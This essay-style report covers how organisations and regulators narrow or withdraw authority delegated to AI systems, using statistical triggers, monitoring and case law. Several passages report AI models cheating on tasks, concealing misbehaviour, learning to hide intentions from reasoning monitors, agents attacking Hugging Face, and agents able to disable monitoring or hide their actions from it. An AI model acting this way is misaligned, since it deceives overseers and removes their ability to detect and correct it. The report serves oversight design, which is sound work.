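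| A change not approved in advance | A test for each update, and a review for unlisted changes | Authority continues if the list covers that kind of learning | Authority ends at once if someone reports the change |
| A measured fall in performance | Each version runs for too short a time to judge | Authority continues until enough errors appear | Authority continues for months |

Software can enforce the strictest rule by computing a fingerprint of the agent's complete state and blocking action if a single byte differs. Zhang and Zhang point out that this detects every recorded change but also rejects many harmless ones. The insurer would be unable to afford it, because the claims system's net gain of £200 a day comes to £73,000 a year, less than the cost of weekly reviews.

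Acting only after a measured fall in accuracy avoids those reviews but responds slowly. Suppose an update raises the error rate from 1% to 3%. A clerk who rechecks 20 decisions a day needs 15 days to check 300. If the insurer withdraws authority when the clerk finds seven or more errors in the 300, it has about an 80% chance of catching the bad version and a 3% chance of stopping a good one. By then the extra errors have cost £6,000. With weekly updates, the clerk checks only 140 decisions before the next version arrives. The purchasing agent's problem would have been even harder to detect this way, because its orders would have looked normal until the company removed a supplier from the register.

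Approval of listed changes is the best default of the three because testing happens before the new version affects anyone. The insurer could run each new model on 300 settled claims. Besides measuring the error rate, it should test whether the model still stays within the limits of its authority and still escalates cases to a person when it should, as Arora and colleagues would require. A model with a 1% error rate could still have stopped referring suspected fraud. The insurer would have to replace the settled claims from time to time, or its engineers might gradually tune the system to those cases.

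A list cannot cover unreported changes or changes outside the system, such as the market disruption in Shajari's trading example. For these, the insurer still needs to watch performance or, as Shajari proposes, derive the system's authority from whatever evidence still applies.

Agents that learn in use are the hardest to fit into any of these rules. Some can now revise their own instructions, skills and memory while they work. Shajari would not presume that an agent keeps its authority after such learning just because its identity is unchanged. Zhang and Zhang cite research in which even harmless experience made agents less safe in high-risk settings, and attackers turned what was correct in one case into harmful general rules. The claims system might pay a hail claim without photographs because the storm destroyed the claimant's phone, then save the lesson that hail claims need no photographs.

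The grantor can limit what an agent may carry from one task to the next. In Arora and colleagues' hospital example, the discharge agent deletes its notes on a patient when the episode of care ends and may permanently keep only anonymised patterns. The insurer could let its system remember how to read a particular garage's invoices but not let it change what evidence a claim requires. It could also hold new lessons in a queue, test them together and release them once a week as a listed change. A useful lesson from Monday would have to wait for the next release, but a clerk would have time to delete the lesson about hail claims before it took effect.

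## Performance triggers that narrow authority

Tests before a release cannot detect a decline that starts afterwards. Suppose garages adopt a new invoice format six weeks into the claims system's 12-week term, and its error rate rises from 1% to 3%. The model has not changed, and the next review is six weeks away. A trigger is a measured event or threshold that changes effective authority. With one in place, the insurer can lower the system's payment limit before the review, without ending the grant or waiting for a board meeting.

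### From a measurement to a lower limit

A performance trigger starts with a sample of the system's decisions. The clerk who rechecks 20 decisions a day should draw them at random from both payments and refusals, not from complaints.

Somebody then has to check each suspected error, since the clerk and the system may only have read an ambiguous policy differently. A second clerk can do this, preferably without knowing which answer came from the system. The insurer also has to decide how many confirmed errors should trigger a restriction, and which part of the system's authority to restrict. Errors in motor claims, for example, are a weak reason to restrict its authority over home claims.

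The lower limit has to reach the software that enforces it. If the trigger only emails the claims department, the system keeps paying at the old limit until somebody reads the message. The duty manager still needs to know, because handlers will have to take the referred claims. So does someone outside the department, which saves money by keeping the limit high. A complete trigger might read:

> When the running total for motor claims passes 5, the payment service lowers their limit from £500 to £100 and refers larger claims to a handler. It notifies the duty manager and the board's risk officer. Only the board may raise the limit again.

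Confirmed errors are one of four things that a trigger can measure.

| Basis of the trigger | Example for the claims system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Confirmed wrong decisions become more common | Harm comes first, and rare failures take long to show |
| Near misses | The bank blocks more payments above the limit | Near misses and harm may not rise together |
| Unfamiliar conditions | A flood brings kinds of damage that the tests left out | The system may cope perfectly well |
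| Loss of monitoring | Nobody has checked a decision for three days | The system may be working normally |

### The cumulative-sum test

The simplest outcome trigger counts errors in a fixed batch, such as seven in 300. If a decline starts halfway through a batch, the good decisions from before it dilute the count. The cumulative-sum test, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection, avoids this by updating a running total after every checked decision. For the claims system, the total *S* after decision *n* is:

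*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *x*ₙ)

Here *x* is ln(0.03/0.01), about +1.10, for a wrong decision and ln(0.97/0.99), about −0.02, for a correct one. A system with a 3% error rate is three times as likely to make an error as one with a 1% rate, and slightly less likely to decide correctly. Taking logarithms lets the insurer add these likelihood ratios across decisions instead of multiplying them. When the total reaches 5, the decisions since it last left zero are about 148 times (*e*⁵) as likely at the 3% rate as at the 1% rate.

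One error raises the total by 1.10, and about 54 correct decisions in a row bring it back down. At a 1% error rate, the system usually makes more than 54 correct decisions between errors, so the total keeps returning to zero. At 3%, it makes only about 32, so the total climbs. Five errors take the total from zero to above 5 if no more than 24 correct decisions fall among them.

Keeping the total from falling below zero prevents past correct decisions from offsetting later errors. Without that floor, 1,000 correct decisions would lower the total to about −20, and the next 18 errors would not bring it back to zero.

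Let *k* be the threshold. At a 3% error rate the total rises by an average of *u* = 0.0132 per decision, and at 1% it would fall by an average of *v* = 0.0092 if there were no floor. Two standard approximations then give the average waits:

decisions needed to catch the decline ≈ (*k* + *e*⁻ᵏ − 1)/*u*

decisions between false alarms ≈ (*e*ᵏ − *k* − 1)/*v*

With a threshold of 5, the test catches the rise from 1% to 3% after about 300 decisions and gives a false alarm about once every 15,000. Both figures ignore overshoot, which occurs because the total goes up in jumps of 1.10 and so usually lands somewhat above 5. In practice, the test takes slightly longer to catch the rise and gives noticeably fewer false alarms.

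The next table applies the same formulas to a clerk who checks 20 decisions a day. Each day at 3% instead of 1% adds £400 of harm.

| Threshold | Average time to catch the decline | Extra harm by then | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 days | £3,100 | 3 months |
| 5 | 15 days | £6,100 | 2 years |
| 7 | 23 days | £9,100 | 16 years |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 delays detection by about a week but makes false alarms about one-ninth as frequent. If a decline happens once a year, the lower threshold is worth using only if a false alarm costs the insurer less than about £800 in staff time and delayed claims.

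The insurer can also speed up detection without lowering the payment limit more often. When the total passes 3, the clerk could start checking 60 decisions a day instead of 20, and the limit would still fall only at 5. That would cut the average detection time from 15 days to about 10, but the clerk would do some unnecessary checking every few months.

A single total for all claims can hide a fault that affects only some of them. Suppose half of the claims are home claims, and only their error rate rises to 3%. The overall rate rises to 2%, and a single total takes about 40 days to reach the threshold. A separate total for home claims, based on ten checks a day, takes about 30 days and shows which authority to narrow. If error rates rise for both kinds of claim at once, the single total reaches the threshold sooner.

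### Rare errors and slow confirmation

Suppose the insurer is worried about disastrous decisions, and the rate of such decisions rises from 1 to 3 in 10,000. With the same threshold, the test needs about 31,000 decisions to detect the increase. That takes a month if the insurer checks every decision, and more than four years if it checks 20 a day. In both examples the system makes about nine errors before the total reaches 5, but rare errors take longer to accumulate. An insurer cannot wait for nine disasters, so it needs another kind of trigger for severe failures.

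Slow confirmation adds further delay. If a claimant appeals a refusal, for example, the insurer may need 30 days to decide who was right. The table shows the average time to catch the rise from 1% to 3% and the extra harm done by then.

| Decisions checked | Errors confirmed at once | Errors confirmed after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 a day | 15 days, £6,100 | 45 days, £18,100 |
| All 1,000 a day | 7 hours, £120 | 30 days, £12,100 |

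When confirmation takes a month, checking 50 times as many decisions reduces the harm by only a third. Hiring someone to settle disputed cases within a week would reduce it more. The insurer should also leave a decision out of the total until its check is complete. If it counts each open case as correct until an error is confirmed, the total stays low for the first month of a decline in performance.

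Some errors are never discovered. If only half of all errors are discovered, a rise in the true error rate from 1% to 3% appears as a rise from 0.5% to 1.5%. A test retuned to those measured rates needs about 600 decisions to detect the change, instead of 300. The original test would hardly work, because its total rises on average only when the measured error rate is above 1.8%.

### Near misses and corrected errors

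A near miss is a mistake caught before it does harm. Near misses are usually more common than harm, so they provide evidence sooner. Suppose the bank blocks 30 payments above the limit for every disastrous payment that gets through. If disastrous payments rise from 1 to 3 in 10,000, blocked payments rise from 30 to 90 in 10,000. A cumulative-sum test on the blocked payments needs only about 1,000 decisions, or one day's work, to detect the increase. The bank logs each blocked payment immediately, so none needs to be confirmed later.

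Near misses work as a trigger only if they rise together with harm. A system that starts splitting large payments into smaller ones would have fewer payments blocked while doing more damage. A fall in near misses can therefore also be a warning, and the insurer should investigate any large change in either direction.

An organisation can also lose this evidence by measuring only the final results, after reviewers have corrected the system's mistakes. The corrections hide how often the system was wrong, a problem Azevedo (2026) calls "masking" in *Minimal Oversight*. In one of the paper's examples, a system gets 67% of cases right and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors, so 90% of the final results are right. Anyone who judged the system by those results would overrate its accuracy by 35%.

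Human review could hide a decline in the claims system in the same way. If people review every decision and catch 70% of the errors, a rise in the system's own error rate from 1% to 3% raises the rate customers see from 0.3% to 0.9%. A trigger set at a 1% error rate in delivered decisions would not fire. Azevedo argues that authority should depend on the uncorrected results, which means recording the system's decisions before anyone changes them.

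Azevedo also gives a formula for how much review a quality target requires. If the system gets a fraction *s* of decisions right and reviewers catch a fraction *c* of its errors, meeting a target *q* requires reviewing at least this share of decisions:

(*q* − *s*)/[(1 − *s*)*c*]

Suppose the insurer wants 99.5% of delivered decisions to be right and its reviewers catch 70% of errors. At a 1% error rate, they must review 71% of decisions. At 3%, the formula gives 119%, so the insurer would miss its target even if reviewers reviewed every decision. It would have to find better reviewers or give the system fewer decisions to make.

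The paper's "autonomy time" is how long a delegated system can run before someone has to intervene. Azevedo derives a scaling law that relates this time to the system's effective capacity, the complexity of the workflow and the speed at which performance drifts. The law comes from first-passage theory, the mathematics of when a moving quantity first reaches a boundary, and covers cases where steady drift matters more than random variation. For example, if the claims system's error rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.2 percentage points a month, it reaches a 3% limit in ten months. If it rises twice as fast, it takes five, so the insurer should schedule its checks according to how fast the system is changing. Azevedo supports the theory with synthetic simulations and a partly real, reconstructed workflow, so it remains unclear how well the law would predict the decline of a working system.

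### Unfamiliar conditions

An insurer that already knows its tests no longer apply has little reason to wait for errors before narrowing the system's authority. Shajari's design, Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization, narrows authority when evidence no longer applies. It distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it applies now. A test of the claims system on ordinary storm damage is still valid during a flood, but it reveals little about flood claims.

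The design works from evidence to authority in four steps:

1. It keeps only the evidence that is both valid and applicable to current conditions.
2. It works out which claims that evidence supports, such as "this agent can trade safely alone". (A "claim" here is a statement about the system, not an insurance claim.)
3. It applies a policy, which sets how much authority the grantor will allow when a given claim has support and when it does not.
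4. It keeps the result at or below the ceiling that the grantor has fixed.

Shajari tested how authority narrows, using a trading agent and a simulated broker. The ceiling was $30,000 an order, and in normal markets the policy let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself. The test then changed the market from normal to unfamiliar without changing the agent, its tools or its evidence. The evidence that the agent could trade safely no longer applied, so the limit fell to $1,000 and the agent could only propose simulated orders. When the market returned to normal, the agent regained its earlier authority.

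In another test, two policies received the same facts. The cautious one cut the limit to $1,000 and ended live trading, while the more tolerant one cut it to $5,000 and let the agent keep trading live on its own. Evidence can therefore show that an old justification no longer holds, but someone still has to decide how much risk to accept without it. A further test changed a dashboard's colour theme, which no evidence depended on, and the agent's authority stayed the same. The software also rejected an order that it had authorised before the agent's authority was narrowed.

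These tests show that the program follows its rules in one domain. They don't show that a monitor would detect an unfamiliar market in time, because the experimenter told the program that the market had become unfamiliar. They also don't show that the list of conditions was complete. If the insurer never recorded that its tests assumed ordinary weather, the claims system would keep the same authority during a flood. Shajari also describes narrowing an agent's authority when its behaviour deteriorates, for example after it reads text planted by an attacker, but did not test this.

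These triggers restrict some systems that would have performed adequately. The claims system might handle flood claims well, and the insurer would then be paying handlers for work the software could have done. That cost is easiest to justify when the new conditions affect many cases at once, because a single flood could produce thousands of similar mistakes before anyone confirms the first.

### Loss of monitoring

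If nobody checks the claims system's decisions, its cumulative total doesn't change, and the insurer may mistake this for good performance. The safest rule makes authority depend on regular proof that monitoring still works. The insurer could extend the system's ten-minute payment permission only while the clerk's results are up to date. If three days passed without a check, the limit would fall to £100, whatever the last results were.

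OpenAI adopted stricter monitoring rules after its own agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. In August, OpenAI paused any internal work on the Astra model that did not yet meet new security requirements, which included more monitoring. OpenAI thought Astra might have critical cyberattack capabilities.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the company's targets for monitoring its models. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the alert goes to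 the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The last rule matters most for trigger design, because the activity stops if the teams are still unsure. Under the more common rule, it would continue until someone proved that something was wrong. But the times are targets, and they are counted from when the monitoring system flags the activity, not from when it begins. If each step took its full time, an agent could keep acting for about an hour after its activity was flagged. The claims system would make about 40 decisions in that time, but the PocketOS deletion took only seconds.

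OpenAI requires this monitoring of models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol during all reinforcement-learning training (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, the monitoring also covers every other use with tools. The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored work uses to run its models. It acknowledges that its earlier monitoring did not cover all training and use with tools.

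Outside researchers have since estimated the size of that earlier gap. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise inside OpenAI by an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had access to OpenAI's code and monitor settings and interviewed about a dozen of its staff. They studied the monitoring as it stood on 21 July, so their results do not cover the expanded system that OpenAI described in August.

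METR estimated that, for models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, about 75% to 94% of agent traffic through one of OpenAI's internal interfaces was eligible for monitoring. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*, adds that the estimate carries substantial uncertainty in both directions, and that 99.2% of the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible. Eligible traffic is only what the monitors could have examined, so these figures do not show what share of misbehaviour the monitors would have caught. A 30-minute target would have no effect on the ineligible 6% to 25% of traffic through the first interface, because that traffic would not have triggered an alert.

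An agent might also switch the monitoring off. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that METR found two settings that could disable monitoring for new agents, and a way for agents to hide hundreds of their recent actions from it. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes. The monitoring therefore has to be tested by something the agent cannot access. The insurer could have a separate program submit a known bad claim every day and narrow the system's authority if the monitor fails to flag it.

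### Automatic triggers and human judgement

An automatic trigger works at night and is unaffected by budget concerns. But it cannot detect that a new clerk has been marking correct decisions as errors, or that a hailstorm has made every claim harder for both people and software. Someone who investigates the alarm can find this out in an afternoon. The difficulty is deciding how much authority the system should have until then.

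The main argument for asking a person first is false alarms, which are especially common when a trigger reacts to single actions. In 2025, Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage* reported that the best automated monitor it tested would have to flag more than one in five harmless actions to catch most sabotage, although human reviewers were even less accurate. At that rate, the claims system would set off more than 200 false alarms a day. Single flags are better used to choose which decisions a person checks, and the errors that person confirms can then count toward the running total.

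Too many false alarms also weaken the trigger. A department that has lost its payment limit three times for no reason will ask the board for a higher threshold or look less carefully for errors. The insurer should record the cause of every alarm so that it can tell whether a threshold is badly set or just inconvenient.

Automatic triggers and human judges can both be gamed, because both depend on the same numbers. The claims department could relabel errors as "customer misunderstandings". The system could keep its measured error rate low by referring every difficult case to a handler. Outsiders could flood the insurer with false complaints to force claims back to overworked staff. Random samples and confirmation by people outside the department make all of this harder.

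The choice of what to count can matter more than the threshold. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if attempts involving cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The higher figure is beyond the range that METR considers reliable. A trigger based only on completed tasks would have counted the cheating as excellent performance.

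METR (2026) also observed the model concealing misbehaviour, but was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, because this suggested that the company would notice anything worse. How reassuring this is depends partly on how developers use what their monitors find. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), researchers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Most of the cheating continued, but the model learned to hide its intentions. If the insurer's engineers trained the claims system to avoid setting off its triggers, they might likewise reduce the number of alarms without reducing the number of errors.

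The best compromise for most systems is to narrow authority automatically and let a person decide what happens next. An unnecessary cut to the payment limit takes some staff time, and the insurer can reverse it the next morning. If the cut comes too late, claimants bear the losses. Evidence of a problem also arrives faster than evidence of reliability. About nine errors are enough to reveal the rise from 1% to 3%, while by the rule of three it takes 250 clean cases to support even a claim that the error rate is below 1.2%. This is a reason to narrow authority quickly and widen it slowly, which fits Zhang and Zhang's rule that authority may shrink at any time but needs evidence to grow.

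Different thresholds for narrowing and widening also keep the limit from switching back and forth between £100 and £500 when the error rate stays close to one of them. Shajari's trading agent regained its authority as soon as the market returned to normal, which is reasonable when only the conditions have changed and the old evidence applies again. Restoring authority that quickly would be a mistake after a run of confirmed errors, because a week without errors does not show that anyone has found the cause.

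The insurer can test the whole chain in advance by planting errors and timing how long the payment limit takes to fall. This is similar to "invalidation latency", which *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) proposes as one measure of whether accountability holds up when a system changes. If the clerk finds the errors in two days but the second clerk takes three weeks to confirm them, a more sensitive statistical test would be wasted effort.

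Quickly narrowing a system's authority is the wrong default where inaction does more harm than error. If software that assigns ambulances starts to make more mistakes, cutting the number of calls it may handle could leave callers waiting when no dispatcher is free. The operator should first respond to an alarm by adding a person to check the assignments as they go out. The operator can then reduce the software's share of the calls as dispatchers become available.

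## Who may withdraw authority, and by what procedure

A trigger can lower a payment limit overnight, but ending a system's authority altogether usually takes a decision by someone entitled to make it. The insurer's board can withdraw the claims system's authority at any time, subject to its contract with the supplier. A regulator that licensed the system needs a reason to withdraw the licence and has to follow a procedure, because the law treats a licence as something of value to its holder. The system may go on deciding claims during that procedure.

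### Notice and a chance to comply

In the United States, section 558(c), which keeps a federal licence in force while a renewal is pending, also governs how agencies withdraw licences. According to the official text on GovInfo, before an agency opens proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, it must tell the holder in writing which facts or conduct may justify the action and give the holder an opportunity to "demonstrate or achieve compliance". The insurer could therefore keep its licence either by showing that it had followed the rules or by fixing the fault.

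The section doesn't say how long the holder has to comply. ATF, the federal bureau that licenses explosives dealers, allows 15 days from receipt of the notice under its rule *§ 555.71 Opportunity for compliance*. If a regulator gave the insurer 15 days while the claims system's error rate was 3% instead of 1%, the delay would add £6,000 of harm. The insurer could then repair the system on the last day and keep its licence. That outcome is sensible for a missing report, but less sensible for a fault that has already cost claimants money.

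An agency may skip both steps if the holder acted wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. An insurer that knew about the higher error rate and hid it from the regulator would probably count as wilful. The safety exception fits a driverless car better than a claims system, since a wrong payment rarely puts anyone in danger. Under the explosives rule, the official has to allege the exception in the notice, which gives the holder a specific claim to dispute.

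### Whether the hearing comes first

The US Constitution forbids the government to take property without due process of law, which usually includes some kind of hearing. Courts generally treat a licence as property once an agency has issued it. If the hearing comes before a faulty AI system is stopped, people remain exposed to the system until the hearing is over.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), about a man whose disability payments had ended without a hearing. The Court weighed three factors:

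1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure leads to a wrong decision, and how much an extra safeguard would probably reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguard.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the U.S. Supreme Court decided that officials could stop disability payments before holding a hearing. Anyone who won the later hearing received full back payment, according to the encyclopedia entry *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*. The Court also thought that an earlier hearing would add little, because disability decisions rest mostly on doctors' written reports.

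Both points apply only partly to AI systems. A dispute over an error rate resembles one over medical reports, since most of the evidence is in logs and rechecked decisions. A hearing is more useful when the dispute is over whether a company lied to its regulator, because the answer depends on who is believable. An operator that later wins its case may also get no equivalent of back payment for the revenue it lost.

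In the earlier comparison, the claims system produced a net gain of £200 a day at a 1% error rate and a net loss of £600 a day at 5%. Let *p* be the probability that the true rate is 5% rather than 1%. Suspending the system before the hearing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × £200 a day, and leaving it running has an expected cost of *p* × £600 a day. Suspending first is better whenever *p* is above 25%. If the two rates are equally likely and the hearing takes three weeks to arrange, the expected cost is £2,100 for suspending first and £6,300 for waiting.

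The calculation shows why a regulator can be justified in suspending a system that is probably working well, although no court would apply the test this mechanically. The justification weakens the longer the hearing is delayed. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court let New York suspend a racehorse trainer's licence without a prior hearing, but found the state's procedure unconstitutional because it did not assure him a prompt hearing afterwards.

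### Germany's list of grounds

German law puts more emphasis on the reasons for revoking a permit. Under section 49 of the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may revoke a lawful permit only on one of five grounds. An English translation held by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, lists them. The middle column applies the grounds to a hypothetical permit for the claims system.

| Ground | Example | Compensation for reliance |
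|---|---|---|
| A law allows revocation, or the permit reserves the power | Complaints double, which the permit names as a reason to revoke | No |
| The holder breaches an obligation attached to the permit | The insurer stops rechecking 20 decisions a day | No |
| The facts change, and keeping the permit would harm the public interest | Fraudsters learn to fake photographs that the model accepts | Yes |
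| The law changes before the holder uses the permit, and keeping it would harm the public interest | Parliament bans automatic refusals before the insurer switches the system on | Yes |
| Revocation is needed to prevent or remove serious harm to the common good | A fault would leave thousands of flood victims without money for shelter | Yes |

The authority may revoke the permit only within one year of learning the facts that justify revocation, and this kind of revocation applies only to the future. Compensation covers the holder's losses from relying on the permit, to the extent that this reliance deserves protection, up to what the permit was still worth to the holder. Suppose the insurer spends £50,000 on connecting its systems, and the authority then revokes the permit because the facts have changed. If 12 weeks remain and the system saves £400 a day in staff time, the permit is worth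 £33,600, and the insurer can recover no more than that.

A permit that was unlawful from the start falls under section 48 instead. A holder who obtained the permit by giving substantially incorrect or incomplete information cannot claim to have relied on the permit, and the authority should generally withdraw it retrospectively. Teaching material from the legal publisher Mohr Siebeck (2026) describes the two sections as a graduated system that takes account of the citizen's reliance.

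The list gives regulators a strong reason to reserve the power to revoke in advance. A regulator that reserves it "if the confirmed error rate exceeds 2%" can later revoke on the first ground without paying compensation. Without that condition, it may have to rely on changed facts and compensate the insurer.

### Whose reliance counts

Both countries' rules mainly protect the licence holder, which for an AI system is usually the operator. The operator may have hired engineers, signed leases or dismissed staff because it expected the licence to last. Under current law, the software itself cannot hold a licence, own property or demand a hearing, so nobody owes it notice or compensation when its authority ends.

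People who use the service may have relied on it just as heavily. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that about 180 elderly residents had no right to a hearing before the government revoked their nursing home's authority to care for them at public expense, though it acknowledged that moving might harm some of them. Annenberg Classroom's *Cutoff Of Benefits To Nursing Home Is Upheld* explains that the government was acting against the home and that the residents' hardship was an indirect result. By the same reasoning, patients who rely on an AI prescription service could lose it without a constitutional right to a hearing.

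Each day of notice protects the operator but exposes the people whom the system harms to more errors, and the notice rule gives them no part in the proceedings. Under section 50 of the German statute, the holder of a permit loses the protections described above if a third party contests the permit and the authority or court annuls it in that party's favour during the challenge. A claimant would first have to show that the permit affected their own rights, which may be difficult when it covers a whole company's claims.

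### Why authority that can be recalled is hard to promise

Grantors sometimes want to assure an operator that they will not interfere. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that a boss inside a firm cannot give this assurance by contract, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. Formal authority therefore stays at the top, and a boss can delegate only informally, through a promise that both sides have an interest in keeping.

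A simplified version of the logic runs as follows. Let *G* be what the boss gains by breaking the promise today, *V* the value per month of keeping the delegation going, and *r* the monthly interest rate. The promise holds as long as:

*G* ≤ *V*/*r*

Suppose the insurer's board promises to let the claims department run the system without interference. The arrangement is worth £100 a month to the board, and *r* is 1%, so its future value is £10,000. The board keeps its promise if overruling an embarrassing but permissible payment would gain it £5,000. But if everyone expects the arrangement to end in three months, its remaining value is only about £300, and the board overrules the payment. An end date therefore weakens such a promise, unless the department expects a renewal.

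Baker and colleagues show that a boss's temptation to break the promise also depends on what the boss knows. A grantor has to monitor an AI system closely to catch failures, but close monitoring also reveals every harmless decision the grantor would have made differently, which can tempt it to break the promise.

After a broken promise, the company that pays for the software may stop investing, even though the software will keep working as before. Suppose a driverless taxi operator can build a £1 million depot that would earn £200,000 a year, and discounts future income at 5% a year. If the operator has no risk of losing its licence, the depot is worth £4 million. If there is a 20% chance each year that the regulator revokes the licence for reasons unrelated to safety, the value falls to £800,000 (£200,000 ÷ (0.05 + 0.20)). That is less than the depot would cost, so the operator doesn't build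 it. The calculation assumes that the depot is worthless without the licence.

Unlike a boss, a regulator can commit itself to a list of grounds for revocation, because courts will enforce the list. If a licence can be revoked only for failures the operator can prevent, the threat of revocation encourages the operator to spend on prevention. Compensating the operator in full for every revocation would go too far, because the operator would then build a second and third depot without considering that its cars might prove unsafe. A revocable licence should make an operator somewhat reluctant to invest money it could not recover, and more willing to keep the human drivers or claims handlers it would need if the licence ended.

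### How California suspended Cruise in 22 days

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, another vehicle struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car braked hard but ran over her. It stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, moving about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. This account comes from the *Order of Suspension* (2023) by California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued Cruise's permits.

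Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the order, the video that officials saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not mention the second movement. The DMV learned of the movement from another agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October, halfway through the 22 days. It suspended the permits on 24 October, with immediate effect.

Vice reported that Cruise denied withholding the footage. A law firm hired to investigate later concluded that Cruise's staff had tried to play the full video, that connection problems had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and that nobody had pointed out the dragging. A hearing could have helped to settle the dispute over what officials were shown and told.

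California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites a rule that the department must suspend a testing permit immediately if the safety of people on the road requires it. The DMV could suspend Cruise quickly because any hearing would come afterwards. Cruise had five days to request a hearing and the DMV then had up to 21 days to hold it, but the request would not have delayed the suspension. The DMV did not have to prove in advance that the cars would hurt someone else, and Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies before it could return.

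The DMV set no end date for the suspension, but it left Cruise's permit for testing with a safety driver in place. In effect, this moved the company back to an earlier stage of testing, in which it could keep collecting evidence with a person ready to take over.

### Why Makena took two and a half years

Makena was an injection intended to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved it on 3 February 2011 through accelerated approval, a route for serious conditions with few treatments. The drug had reduced early births in a first trial, which the FDA accepted as a sign that babies would probably be healthier. The FDA required a second trial to confirm the benefit. Results published in 2019 showed that the drug reduced neither early births nor illness and death among newborns.

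On 5 October 2020, the FDA centre that had approved Makena proposed to withdraw that approval. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) describes the procedure that followed. The intervals below are calculated from the report's dates and the final decision on 6 April 2023.

| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Company requests a hearing | 9 days |
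| FDA grants the request | 308 days |
| Both sides prepare | 425 days |
| Three-day hearing, report, written responses and final decision | 171 days |
| Total | 913 days |

Four-fifths of the time passed between the request for a hearing and its first day. Witten spent the last year of that period handling document requests, choosing experts and wording the questions they would answer. The acting head of FDA had stepped aside because of her earlier involvement with the drug, so the agency's chief scientist took over her role.

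The company, Covis, agreed at the hearing that the second trial had not confirmed the drug's benefit, and that failure alone was enough for FDA to withdraw the drug. But Covis argued that the trial had enrolled women at lower risk, many of them in Ukraine and Russia, and that the drug might still help some patients. FDA's reviewers answered that the second trial was nearly four times as large as the first and that they had found no subgroup in which the drug worked. The outside experts voted 15–0 that the trial had not verified a benefit. NPR's *FDA pulls the only approved drug for preventing premature birth* (2023) reports that they then voted 14–1 to remove the drug, though their vote did not bind the commissioner.

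Makena stayed legal until the day FDA decided to withdraw it, when the withdrawal took effect. Its possible side effects included blood clots and depression, according to Fortune (2023). RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that Covis asked for time to let patients finish their courses and to use up its stock, and that FDA refused. Fortune describes the case as the first in which FDA had to force a drug with this kind of approval off the market. Earlier manufacturers had given up once FDA made its intention clear.

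Cruise's suspension and Makena's withdrawal differ in more than procedure. California was responding to a visible injury with a suspension it could lift, while FDA was making a final decision about a drug whose main problem was lack of benefit, on evidence that experts could dispute. But much of the difference comes from who gained from delay. Cruise was off the road until it satisfied the regulator, so it had a strong reason to cooperate quickly, whereas Covis could keep selling Makena until the regulator finished, so it made money from each extension.

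Congress changed the procedure in December 2022, but the new law exempted withdrawals already under way, including Makena's. FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to have started before it grants accelerated approval, and companies must report on the trial's progress every 180 days. A company facing withdrawal gets notice, a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, and a written appeal instead of the old hearing. The public can comment, and the company can ask for an expert committee if none has yet advised on the withdrawal.

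FDA first used the new procedure on Pepaxto, a cancer drug, which it proposed to withdraw in July 2023 and withdrew in February 2024. The process took seven months, much less than 913 days, but Pepaxto's maker had already stopped selling the drug in the United States and so had less to gain from delay.

### Current powers over AI systems

Few regulators have a specific power to withdraw an AI system's authority, and most of those powers are new. The table shows their status in early October 2026.

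| Power | Who decides | In force? | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: vary, suspend or withdraw a self-driving vehicle's authorisation | Secretary of State | No; planned for the second half of 2027 | None |
| Britain: vary, suspend or withdraw a driverless passenger permit | Secretary of State, in England | Yes, since May 2026 | None |
| California: suspend or revoke a driverless permit | DMV | Yes | Cruise, October 2023 |
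| California: restrict part of a driverless fleet's operations | DMV | Yes, under rules revised in 2026 | None |
| EU: restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model | European Commission | Yes, since 2 August 2026 | None |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also provides milder measures. The minister can fine a company or order it to comply with its obligations or put right the harm it caused. These measures make the power to withdraw more credible, since a minister whose only option was to take a whole fleet off the road would hesitate to do so over a minor breach.

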